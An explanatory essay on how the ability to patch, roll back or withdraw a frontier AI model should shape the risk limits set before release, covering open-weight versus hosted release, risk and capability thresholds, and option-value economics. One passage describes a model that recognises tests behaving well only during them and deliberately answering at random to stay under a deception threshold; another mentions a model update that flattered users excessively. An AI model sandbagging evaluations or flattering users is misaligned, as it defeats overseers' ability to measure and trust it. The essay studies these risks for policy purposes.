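# How the ability to withdraw an AI model affects the risk accepted at its release

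## What is being decided when a frontier model is released?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It can write software, explain a chemistry protocol and translate a contract. The abilities that make it useful to a drug laboratory or a security team may also help someone plan an attack, so a developer that releases such a model accepts some risk of harm, even if it has never quantified that risk. The developer or a regulator can set a limit on the risk. How much risk is acceptable depends largely on what the developer can still do after release. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can repair it, replace it or switch it off, but if it has offered the model for download, it cannot control the copies other people already have.

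The models that count as "frontier" change as the technology advances. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, and newer models have since surpassed all three.

A developer can keep a model's weights private or publish them. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, which adjusts them repeatedly against examples until the model produces useful output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to produce, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with the very large file of weights and enough hardware can run the model, study it, or change its behaviour by training it a little further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning costs much less than the original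 training, so whoever obtains the weights can adapt the model without paying for the most expensive step.

Most downloadable models are "open-weight", although many people call them "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most downloadable releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The missing parts matter less for risk than one might expect, because the weights alone are enough to reuse and repurpose a model.

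There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. Researchers who could never afford to train a frontier model can study the internals of one, hospitals can run one without sending patient data to a third party, and speakers of small languages can adapt one that its maker never tuned for them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the Chinese company DeepSeek made independent safety research on a near-frontier system possible by publishing its R1 model. Bengio and colleagues think that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may well outweigh the added risk. The decision is harder for strong models, where the gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed. The same review puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks.

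### Forms of release, in order of lost control

There are several forms of release between keeping a model secret and making it public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, Bengio and colleagues list seven, and Meta's policy on catastrophic risk, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, distinguishes internal, limited, controlled, closed and open deployment. To analyse withdrawal, we need to distinguish only five forms and identify who holds which controls in each.

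A patch changes a released model or its safeguards while the model stays in use. A rollback replaces the model with an earlier version. A withdrawal ends access for some or all users. A recall also recovers or disables copies that other people already hold.

| Form of release | Who can monitor use | Who can patch or roll back | Who can withdraw access | Who can recall copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
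| Internal use | Developer | Developer | Developer | No outside copies exist |
| A few chosen testers, on the developer's servers | Developer | Developer | Developer, tester by tester | No outside copies exist |
| Hosted service | Developer, within its own service | Developer, for all users at once | Developer, for one user or all | No outside copies exist |
| Download for approved users | Each holder; the developer knows only who received the file | Each holder; the developer can offer a new version | Developer can refuse further downloads | Nobody, by technical means |
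| Open weights | Nobody centrally | Each holder; the developer can offer a new version | Developer or hosting site can take down its own page | Nobody |

Internal use leaves every control with the developer, but it still carries risk. Meta's framework treats humans losing control of a system as about equally likely under any form of deployment, including internal use.

A staged release widens access to a model in steps, with a decision before each one, and often begins with a few chosen testers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with selected customers on a hosted system, because the provider can then update or shut down every instance with little disruption. Solaiman notes that testers do share passwords and screens, but this only gives other people access that the developer can cut off.

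A hosted service extends the same arrangement to the public, through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests to the model. The provider can check who its customers are, log their requests, limit how fast they send them, block dangerous ones and close accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the general idea to the researcher Toby Shevlane, who named it "structured access". When an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter users excessively, the company went back to an earlier version, which it could do because the model ran on its own service. However, a provider sees the requests that pass through its interface but much less of what customers build with the answers.

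A developer's control over a model drops most sharply when someone first downloads the weights. A developer that gives the weights only to approved users has their names, and perhaps a signed licence, but cannot see what they do with the model on their own machines. Solaiman judged this gating technically unreliable, because researchers share files within their own circles, but still of some use as an obstacle. Licences are also weak protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models, a use the licence expressly forbade.

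The developer of an open-weight model has no list of who holds copies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, had more than three million downloads a month on the sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can publish a repaired version, but each holder chooses whether to adopt it. The developer can also ship a filter for harmful requests with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable.

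Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the point where weights become public. Before then, a developer can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor for abuse or shut the system down, but afterwards it can do none of these. That boundary seems right for monitoring and public misuse, but for recall it arguably belongs one step earlier, when approved users can download the weights, because a single recipient can make the release effectively open by passing the file on.

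### Limits on risk, and the measures that stand in for them

In this literature, risk is the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. A risk threshold is a limit on that combination, which a developer or regulator sets before deciding on release. In aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour under US guidance. For AI, Koessler and colleagues offer a template, with the numbers left blank, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points.

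Nobody can yet fill in those blanks with much confidence, so developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through acquiring a biological weapon, at which the developer must add extra safeguards or stop the release. Testers can measure ability far more easily than they can estimate the chance of an attack. But risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared, and a test of the model alone covers none of these. Koessler and colleagues looked at company policies in 2024 and found that the companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and seldom how likely that was.

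A compute threshold is an even less direct measure of risk, since it is based on the number of elementary calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 calculations to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. More computing power has tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can count it before training is finished, so it is a convenient first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Koessler and colleagues advise against using it to decide whether a release may go ahead.

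Company documents do not always distinguish between these terms. OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". Meta's current framework uses the same phrase for levels (moderate, high, critical) that depend on how much a model would contribute to a catastrophic scenario, and it gives no figure for how probable the scenario is. By the definition above, these levels are closer to capability thresholds. A corporate policy that uses the term "risk threshold" therefore may not specify a likelihood.

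### Before release and after harm

Lawyers and economists call a rule *ex ante* if it applies before the event and *ex post* if it applies afterwards. A limit on acceptable risk that a developer sets before release is an ex ante measure. Rolling back a model after complaints, or closing the account of a user who tried to build malware, is an ex post one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the ordinary sequence of risk management, taken from international standards, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk while it is still planning, before it has identified or measured any particular danger.

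The timing of the risk limit matters because, by the time a model is ready for release, its developer has spent a great deal of money on it and has a strong incentive to find the measured risk tolerable. Koessler and colleagues make this a main argument for fixing the limit in advance. They also concede that a developer that can no longer move the limit has more reason to bias the risk estimate downward.

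Residual risk, one of three further quantities in the comparison between estimate and limit, is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Suppose a model can help an amateur write malware, and a filter stops 95 of every 100 such requests. The residual risk is the danger from the other five. It also depends on the form of release. If the developer publishes the model's weights along with the filter, users who mean harm will delete the filter, and the residual risk will rise towards its level without one.

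Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If a free model already helps with malware, releasing a second one that gives the same help adds little risk, though the total danger remains. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded broad agreement that openness should be judged by marginal risk. The 2026 edition cautions that many small increases can add up to a large one.

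A safety margin is the gap that a cautious decision-maker keeps between the estimated risk and the limit, in case the estimate is wrong. If the limit on some catastrophe is one chance in 10,000 a year, and estimates of this kind might be off by a factor of ten, a developer that releases only at an estimate below one in 100,000 has allowed for the error. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that open-weight models need a larger margin because they lack most of the safeguards that work after release. The capability level that triggers action should therefore be set more conservatively. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes model weights, wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

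### A step in one direction only

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any later date, but nobody can reverse that step. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, studying misuse between releases, and today anyone can download it. No developer can withdraw an open model, because that would require finding and deleting every copy, including those on private disks in other countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that the misuse of open-weight models therefore concerns all states, wherever the developer is.

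Still, not every hosted model can be fully withdrawn. Its weights can be stolen, and the stolen model could then circulate with its safeguards removed. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they report research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Weights can also leak. Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days. A competitor can also copy a model without its weights by training another model to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation. The copy may be imperfect, but it keeps running after the original is switched off.

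Access to open weights varies between people and over time. When a site such as Hugging Face takes a model down, motivated people will find it elsewhere, but many casual users will give up. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so for now only well-funded groups can misuse them in the most serious ways. The ability to withdraw a model is therefore a matter of degree. It is high for a well-guarded hosted service and very low for published weights, and no takedown request or licence has closed that gap.

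A developer choosing how to release a model is therefore also choosing how many of its own mistakes it will be able to correct. How much stricter should the limit on acceptable risk be when nobody can take the release back? Has the ability to withdraw hosted models proved reliable enough to justify a looser limit for them?

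## How can a limit on risk be set in advance?

A limit on risk has to exist before it can be tightened for releases that cannot be undone, and much of the work of writing one is deciding what it measures. "No more than one chance in a million" means little unless the limit also specifies the outcome, who is exposed to the risk, the time period and the baseline for comparison. Koessler and colleagues work through these choices.

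A limit might cover deaths from any use of a model, or only deaths from biological attacks. The narrower the category, the lower the limit has to be, because it covers a smaller share of the total risk. The US space industry, for instance, used to have a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. Likewise, a limit for one year has to be lower than a limit for ten. A one-year limit suits the business calendar, but it would miss the risk from a group that needs several years to develop a weapon.

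The limit also needs a rule for deciding which harms count as caused by the model. Lawyers ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" some act. Used alone for AI, that test would include an enormous number of harms to which a model contributed only slightly. A limit could therefore count only direct effects, such as harm to users or harm by malicious users, and exclude indirect ones such as job losses. For dangers that existed before AI, the limit usually applies to marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds. Koessler and colleagues want this increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

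### Numbers from other industries

Regulators in older industries have answered these questions and published numbers. Koessler and colleagues collected these examples:

| Industry | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
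| Many regulators, several industries | Death of an individual | 1 in a million a year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |
| Dutch nuclear power | 10 × N deaths | 1 in 100,000, divided by N², a year |

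*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts the aviation figure into one catastrophic failure in 114,155 years of flying by a single plane.

Several of these regulators use two limits. An activity may not go ahead if its risk exceeds the upper limit, and the operator doesn't have to reduce the risk further once it is below the lower limit. If the risk is between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This rule is usually called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable", and critics find it vague.

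The Dutch rule sets stricter limits for larger accidents. For 10 deaths (N = 1), the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year. For 100 deaths (N = 10) it is 1 in 10 million, and for 1,000 deaths it is 1 in a billion. An accident ten times as large must be a hundred times less likely, so the expected number of deaths allowed (probability times deaths) falls tenfold. The limit falls with the inverse square of N, not exponentially as Koessler and colleagues describe it. Dividing by N alone would keep expected deaths constant, with no extra strictness for catastrophes.

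Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Judging by the table, copying would not give AI a clear limit. The acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people differs by a factor of 100,000 between the British and Swiss rules, so a developer that wanted a lenient precedent could find one.

The other methods are to look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving, or to weigh costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need the second method because its benefits may have no parallel in any other industry. Maritime regulators have used it by calculating how much benefit society gets from aviation for each death it accepts, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying that ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may leave out the value of a fundamental scientific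 advance. Whatever the method, Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin where the harm is irreversible.

### Using the limit to decide, or to set other limits

A limit on risk can be used in two ways. Most industries use it directly. A company estimates the risk of a planned activity and compares the estimate with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. A developer that crosses the limit could be required to notify its board or a regulator, which might hold a veto, or to run another round of tests, rather than being refused automatically.

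An AI developer could also use a risk threshold indirectly, at an earlier stage, to set its capability thresholds. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use their safety goals to judge whether power plants in general need new safety requirements. The developer would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then build risk models that trace how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. It would use these to estimate the level of ability at which the risk exceeds the limit, and set the capability threshold there. When a release approaches, testers would only have to measure the ability.

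Koessler and colleagues argue that starting from risk makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever it measured is acceptable. They also see three other advantages. The public cares about risk itself, whereas a capability score may measure something harmless. A common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a developer compare the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. A risk limit also leaves companies free to find better or cheaper safeguards, while a rule that prescribes particular ones may soon be out of date.

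A limit on risk is hard to set in advance because past incidents provide little data and researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. A general-purpose model also has countless uses, many of which its developer cannot foresee or fairly be held responsible for. Setting a limit also means deciding how much a life is worth and how much future generations count, and people will not easily agree on either. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. Because companies might produce conveniently low estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different stages of an attack, which would make it harder for any one assessor to skew the total.

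Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The risk thresholds should inform both the capability thresholds and the decisions without determining either. A company could even keep a capability threshold that seems too lax given its risk estimates, if the capability has large benefits or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates. That flexibility makes sense given the poor quality of the estimates, but it leaves companies with much of the discretion that a limit fixed in advance was supposed to remove. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limits, since regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies.

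### From tolerated risk to required safeguards

Campos and colleagues turn the indirect use into a procedure and add a measurable target for the safeguards. The procedure begins with a risk tolerance, their term for a risk threshold. Where severity is hard to measure, a described scenario can be used instead. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This figure is only an illustration, but it is much looser than the limits in the table above.

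The developer then translates the tolerance into key risk indicators, which are measurable signals that stand in for risk. The most important is usually a score on a test of the model's abilities. To find the score that matters, experts break a scenario into steps and estimate how a given ability would change each one. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds. The experts might determine which hacking tasks a model must be able to do before it adds 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. A score on those tasks would then correspond to a level of real-world risk.

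Next come key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes three kinds:

- Containment indicators measure how hard it would be to steal the model.
- Deployment indicators measure, for example, how many requests a month get past the model's safeguards (a "jailbreak").
- Assurance indicators measure the positive evidence that a model capable of serious harm will not cause it. In early 2025 no method could provide strong evidence of this kind for language models.

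In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, must have security level 3 against theft to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Establishing such links "remains challenging" with current methods, according to a footnote to the example.

Risk tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. If the developer cannot reach the required level of control, it must pause development. Few safeguards work against the most serious risks, so in practice a developer has to treat its safeguards as fixed and limit the model's capabilities. An open-weight model has fewer controls available, so it must be less capable to meet the same tolerance.

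Most of this work can be done before the model is finished. Campos and colleagues want developers to set the tolerance, model the risks and choose the thresholds before the final training run. Developers would then have only the measurements and an open-ended search for unforeseen dangers left to do when a delay costs the most.

### A worked example

The following calculation shows how a risk limit becomes a capability limit. Every input is fictional.

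Suppose a regulator tolerates an extra chance of 1 in 10,000 a year that a new model leads to a mass-casualty attack, and that would-be attackers make 200 attempts a year. For events this rare, the yearly chance of an attack is very nearly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. The tolerated rise in the chance of success per attempt is therefore

(1 / 10,000) ÷ 200 = 0.0000005, or 5 in 10 million.

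No test could detect a change that small, so we need a baseline to get something testable. Suppose that without the model one attempt in a million succeeds, and that an attacker must get through five stages in a row. If the model helps at just one stage, it is allowed to multiply the chance of passing that stage by at most 1.5, which would raise overall success from 1 to 1.5 in a million. If novices now pass the stage 4% of the time, the capability threshold is 6%.

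Testers can look for a rise from 4% to 6% by giving one group of novices the model and another group only the internet. But the trial would be expensive, because reliably telling the two rates apart by the usual statistical standards would take nearly 2,000 people in each group.

The answer also depends heavily on two inputs that nobody knows well. The table below varies each by a factor of ten in either direction. The last three columns give the largest factor by which the model may multiply the chance of passing one stage, for three baselines.

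| Attempts a year | Tolerated rise per attempt | Baseline 1 in 10 million | Baseline 1 in a million | Baseline 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 in a million | 51 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 5 in 10 million | 6 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 2,000 | 5 in 100 million | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.005 |

In the top right and bottom left cells, the limit is the same as before because the errors cancel. In the other two cells, they compound. With few attempts and a low baseline, the limit allows a model to make a stage 51 times easier to pass. If novices already passed that stage 4% of the time, such an increase would be impossible, so no model could exceed the limit. With many attempts and a high baseline, the limit allows a model to improve the odds by only half a percent, which no trial could detect. The same risk limit can therefore permit nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on whose estimates of the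 attempts and baseline the regulator accepts.

The calculation also assumes that the model does not lead more people to try. If the model raised the number of attempts from 200 to 300, it would use up all of the tolerated risk even if it made no one more skilled.

Safeguards also change the result. Suppose a filter on a hosted service denies help to nine attackers in ten. The rise for the tenth could then be ten times as large, at 5 in a million, before the average rise reached the limit. This higher figure does not apply to a model published with the same filter, because attackers can remove the filter.

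### Thresholds that skip the probability of attack

Some researchers set capability thresholds by judgement, without first estimating how likely an attack is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers eight kinds of risk, from weapons to discrimination and job losses. Most of its thresholds are described in words, but a few have numbers.

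Under one proposal for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model poses an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success at any stage of an attack by at least 25 percentage points. The threshold is also 25 points when experts grade attack plans for accuracy or completeness. When testers compare novices with experts, the threshold is halfway between the two, provided that the gain is at least 10 points.

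A limit set as a fixed number of percentage points is easy to apply, but it does not correspond to a fixed amount of risk. With the fictional inputs above, if novices already pass a stage half the time, a rise of 25 points multiplies their success rate by 1.5 and adds exactly as much risk as the regulator tolerates. If they pass it 4% of the time, the same rise multiplies their success rate by more than seven and adds about twelve times that much risk.

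A model reaches the threshold for deception if it can tell with at least 60% accuracy whether it is in a test or in real use, where guessing would give 50%. Raman and colleagues call the 60% figure preliminary. A model that recognises tests might behave well only during them, which would make all the other results untrustworthy. A sufficiently deceptive model could
 stay below the threshold by deliberately answering at random and scoring 50%.

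The paper defines an intolerable risk in terms of severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality, the economy or social values. Irreversibility is not part of that definition, but it affects how the paper rates harms and chooses safety margins. The case study on misinformation rates an irreversible effect as more severe than a reversible one, other things being equal. The paper also advises keeping models intended for open release well below the level of a human expert, because nobody can withdraw published weights.

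Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify accepting an intolerable risk, and they allow risks to be weighed against benefits only below that level. Koessler and colleagues would count the benefits when setting the limit itself. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because choosing a threshold of 25 points rather than 5 already implies a judgement about how much useful capability is worth keeping. Raman and colleagues themselves say that a threshold should not be so low that any detectable effect counts as intolerable.

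### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough. This is a problem even for biological risks that don't involve AI. Raman and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The top of that range is 23 times the bottom, and other specialists still contested the assumptions behind it.

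Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made one of the first systematic attempts to quantify risks from AI. Their paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, presents nine risk models, each for a different kind of cyberattack. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The researchers first estimated these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using case histories and threat intelligence. Experts then estimated how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two cybersecurity benchmarks.

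Each expert gave a range as well as a best guess. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how a computer then draws many random values from those ranges and combines them. The resulting distribution of possible total risks shows how uncertain the total is.

Nine human experts took part, but they assessed only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human specialist checked the models' answers for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher when attackers used the best AI available at the time than in the baseline, but this finding rests largely on the judgement of language models. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts predicted a smaller increase in total risk than the human experts did, and were more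 confident in their prediction.

The human experts disagreed far more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about probabilities of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attempts has no upper limit. This disagreement still matters for any limit that developers derive from capability tests, because those tests don't measure how many people will try. Disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now.

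They still prefer numbers to capability thresholds alone. Without an estimate of risk, a developer cannot know how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient. Raman and colleagues also observe that capability tests contain an implicit tolerance for risk. This reply seems correct, if limited. Anyone who decides that 25 points are too many and 20 are not has assumed something about how many attackers there are and how much harm they could do. Leaving those assumptions unstated makes them harder to criticise without making them more accurate.

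However, the reply does not make the estimates good enough to decide a release. To handle uncertainty cautiously, Raman and colleagues suggest that developers require the upper end of the estimated range, not just the average, to stay below the threshold. This works for a gain measured in a trial, where more participants will narrow the range, but it works badly for the total risk of an attack. If the range for that risk covers several powers of ten, its upper end will exceed almost any strict limit, and the developer must either release nothing or loosen the limit until it permits what the developer already wanted to do.

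For now, the estimates are more useful for finding out where people disagree. Two experts who would set the threshold at 6% and at 24% can trace the difference to, say, the number of attempts they expect, and then look for evidence on that. An advantage of capability thresholds is that two teams running the same test should get similar results. Both points favour the compromise that Koessler and colleagues recommend, which is to use risk estimates to help set the capability threshold and then base the decision on that threshold.

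Developers have not yet tied acceptable risk to actual harm, and in April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still listed this as an open problem. One obstacle is that no one has all the information needed. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on how many people want to carry out an attack and how competent they are.

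## Why should a release that cannot be undone face a stricter limit?

Tse and colleagues, like Raman and colleagues, want a stricter limit for models that anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw them. A regulator can't work out from that advice how much stricter the limit should be. It is also unclear why a developer that has already counted all the harm it expects from a release should add anything more for irreversibility. Economists answered that question in the 1970s while thinking about wild land, and their answer depends on what the decision-maker expects to learn.

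### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and separate work by Claude Henry the same year showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be slower to take an irreversible step, even if waiting has drawbacks. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the argument using two periods and one tract of land. In the first period, a planner can either develop the land permanently or leave it wild and decide again in the second. The planner knows what development would yield today but not what the land will be worth in future, since it might shelter a species with some medical use. By the second period, research has revealed what the land is worth.

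Some made-up figures show why waiting has value. Suppose the land will later be worth 6 if developed, and either 10 or 0, with equal chances, if left wild. A planner who has to decide now should develop, because the wild land is worth only 5 on average. A planner who waits for the research will develop only if the wild land turns out to be worthless, and so gets 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 2, and the planner should develop at once only if an early start brings in more than that.

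The general rule is an inequality:

average of (the better choice in each case) ≥ the better of (the average of each choice)

The two sides are equal only when the information could never change the decision. Fisher and Hanemann call the difference between them "option value". It doesn't come from a dislike of risk, because the planner in their proof maximises only the average outcome. Including option value doesn't count the same harm twice, because a developer that adds up the expected harm of an irreversible release has still left out the value of being able to act on later information.

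Option value is a reason to wait, but it need not be large, and the benefits of acting now can outweigh it. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of a wild relative of corn, from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, that might be bred into a perennial crop. In their partly hypothetical calculation, the expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from developing the plant's habitat and $0.763 billion from preserving the habitat. The option value is $0.328 billion, so a planner should still develop the land if the immediate benefits of doing so exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

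Finance researchers had reached a similar idea independently. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which popularized the idea, treats the chance to invest as a financial option, a right to buy at a set price without any obligation to do so. A company uses up this right when it invests, so the value of the right is part of the investment's cost. A profitable project can therefore still be worth postponing. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) states that a company should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

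People seem to behave roughly as the theory recommends. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested portfolio and investment choices and found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will take a less irreversible position today.

For AI, publishing the weights corresponds to developing the land, and hosting corresponds to leaving it wild.

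### When the argument holds

Irreversibility justifies waiting only if useful information will arrive before the next decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. A developer that holds a model back for six months without testing it may learn very little. Testing doesn't help either if the developer would release the model whatever the tests found.

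Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the planner learns just as much without taking the irreversible step, an assumption they call very important. It is plausible for land, because botanists can study a wild plant without anyone developing its habitat. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* examines the opposite case, where only the irreversible step produces new information, and uses the example of releasing genetically modified organisms to show that the irreversibility effect can then disappear.

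AI falls between the two cases. Developers can alter a model's weights privately and test the result, and they can watch how people use a hosted version. But nobody can observe in advance everything that thousands of strangers will do with a downloaded copy. The argument for waiting therefore applies only to dangers that hosting or private testing can reveal.

Economists also disagree about how far the effect extends beyond simple choices. The original proofs apply to all-or-nothing decisions, or to benefits that rise in proportion to the amount of development. Later researchers studied choices along a scale, such as how much capital a firm should buy, and concluded that the effect often fails there. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) dispute this in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. They argue that some conditions that others called necessary are only sufficient, so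 the effect can hold without them, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one exception, where the decision-maker is very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

This dispute matters little for a single set of weights, which a developer either publishes or doesn't. But it could matter for a policy that limits how capable a published model can be, because capability is a matter of degree.

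### AI releases as options

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies option theory to the release schedules of AI companies, which tend to go long periods without a release, put out a burst of small fixes, and occasionally replace the underlying model.

In Buhai's theory, the state of a company's technology and reputation drifts at random, and only the company observes it directly. The company can reset that state with a patch, which is cheap and easy to reverse, or with a "pivot", such as a move to a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse. The public sees only noisy reports on performance and safety, and the company controls how often these appear. Customers adopt the product once their opinion of it is high enough.

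Buhai proves that the company does best by doing nothing while the state stays within a certain band, patching when the state falls to the bottom of the band, and pivoting when it reaches the top. Just before a major reset, the company openly and briefly stops publishing reports. Debt does not affect when the company patches, as long as a new owner could easily reverse the patch. Debt can distort when the company pivots, but the resulting loss of value cannot exceed the cost of making the least reversible switch after a takeover. Buhai calls this gap the "irreversibility wedge".

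The theory explains why a company would make reversible changes more readily than irreversible ones. A regulator cannot use it to decide how much risk to accept, because it includes only the company's own payoffs. Harm to other people counts only if it loses the company money or damages its reputation. "Irreversible" also has a weaker meaning in the theory, where a pivot is expensive to undo but does not leave copies of a model in strangers' hands. The mathematics relies on simplifying assumptions, such as that the public can always see when the company has stopped reporting, and that good and bad companies' technology drifts in the same way.

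Buhai proposes checking the predictions against release notes and published evaluations. The predicted silence would be a problem for safety because outsiders would get the least information just before the company's least reversible decisions, when it would be most useful to them.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much the ability to withdraw a model could change the limit. All its figures are illustrative.

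Suppose a model brings benefits worth B a month for T months, after which it is obsolete. With probability p it proves dangerous and does harm H a month until the developer withdraws it after t months. The t months include the time it takes to notice the harm as well as the time it takes to switch the model off. The expected value of the release is

(1 − p) × BT + p × t × (B − H)

Setting this to zero gives the probability of danger at which the release breaks even:

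p* = BT / (BT + t(H − B))

Let B = 1, H = 100 and T = 24, so that a dangerous model does a hundred times as much harm each month as it does good.

| Release | Months of exposure if dangerous | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, no withdrawal possible | 24 | 1% |
| Hosted, withdrawn after a year | 12 | 2.0% |
| Hosted, withdrawn after six months | 6 | 3.9% |
| Hosted, withdrawn after one month, but a tenth of use survives | 3.3 | 6.8% |
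| Hosted, withdrawn completely after one month | 1 | 19.5% |

In the fourth row, stolen or imitated copies might keep a tenth of the use going for the remaining 23 months, which would make the exposure 1 + (0.1 × 23) = 3.3 months.

If a hosted model can be withdrawn within a month, its break-even probability is almost 20 times as high as for open weights. If the developer needs a year to notice the harm and act, it is only twice as high. When harm is very large compared with benefit, the ratio between the two limits approaches T/t, or 24 in the best case here. The justification for a looser limit on hosted models therefore depends mostly on how fast withdrawal is in practice, which has to be judged from past cases rather than theory.

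At the break-even probability of danger, 19.5%, the release does as much expected harm as good, so a sensible limit would be well below that. A rule that penalises large accidents more than in proportion to their size, as the Dutch nuclear rule does, would lower every figure in the table.

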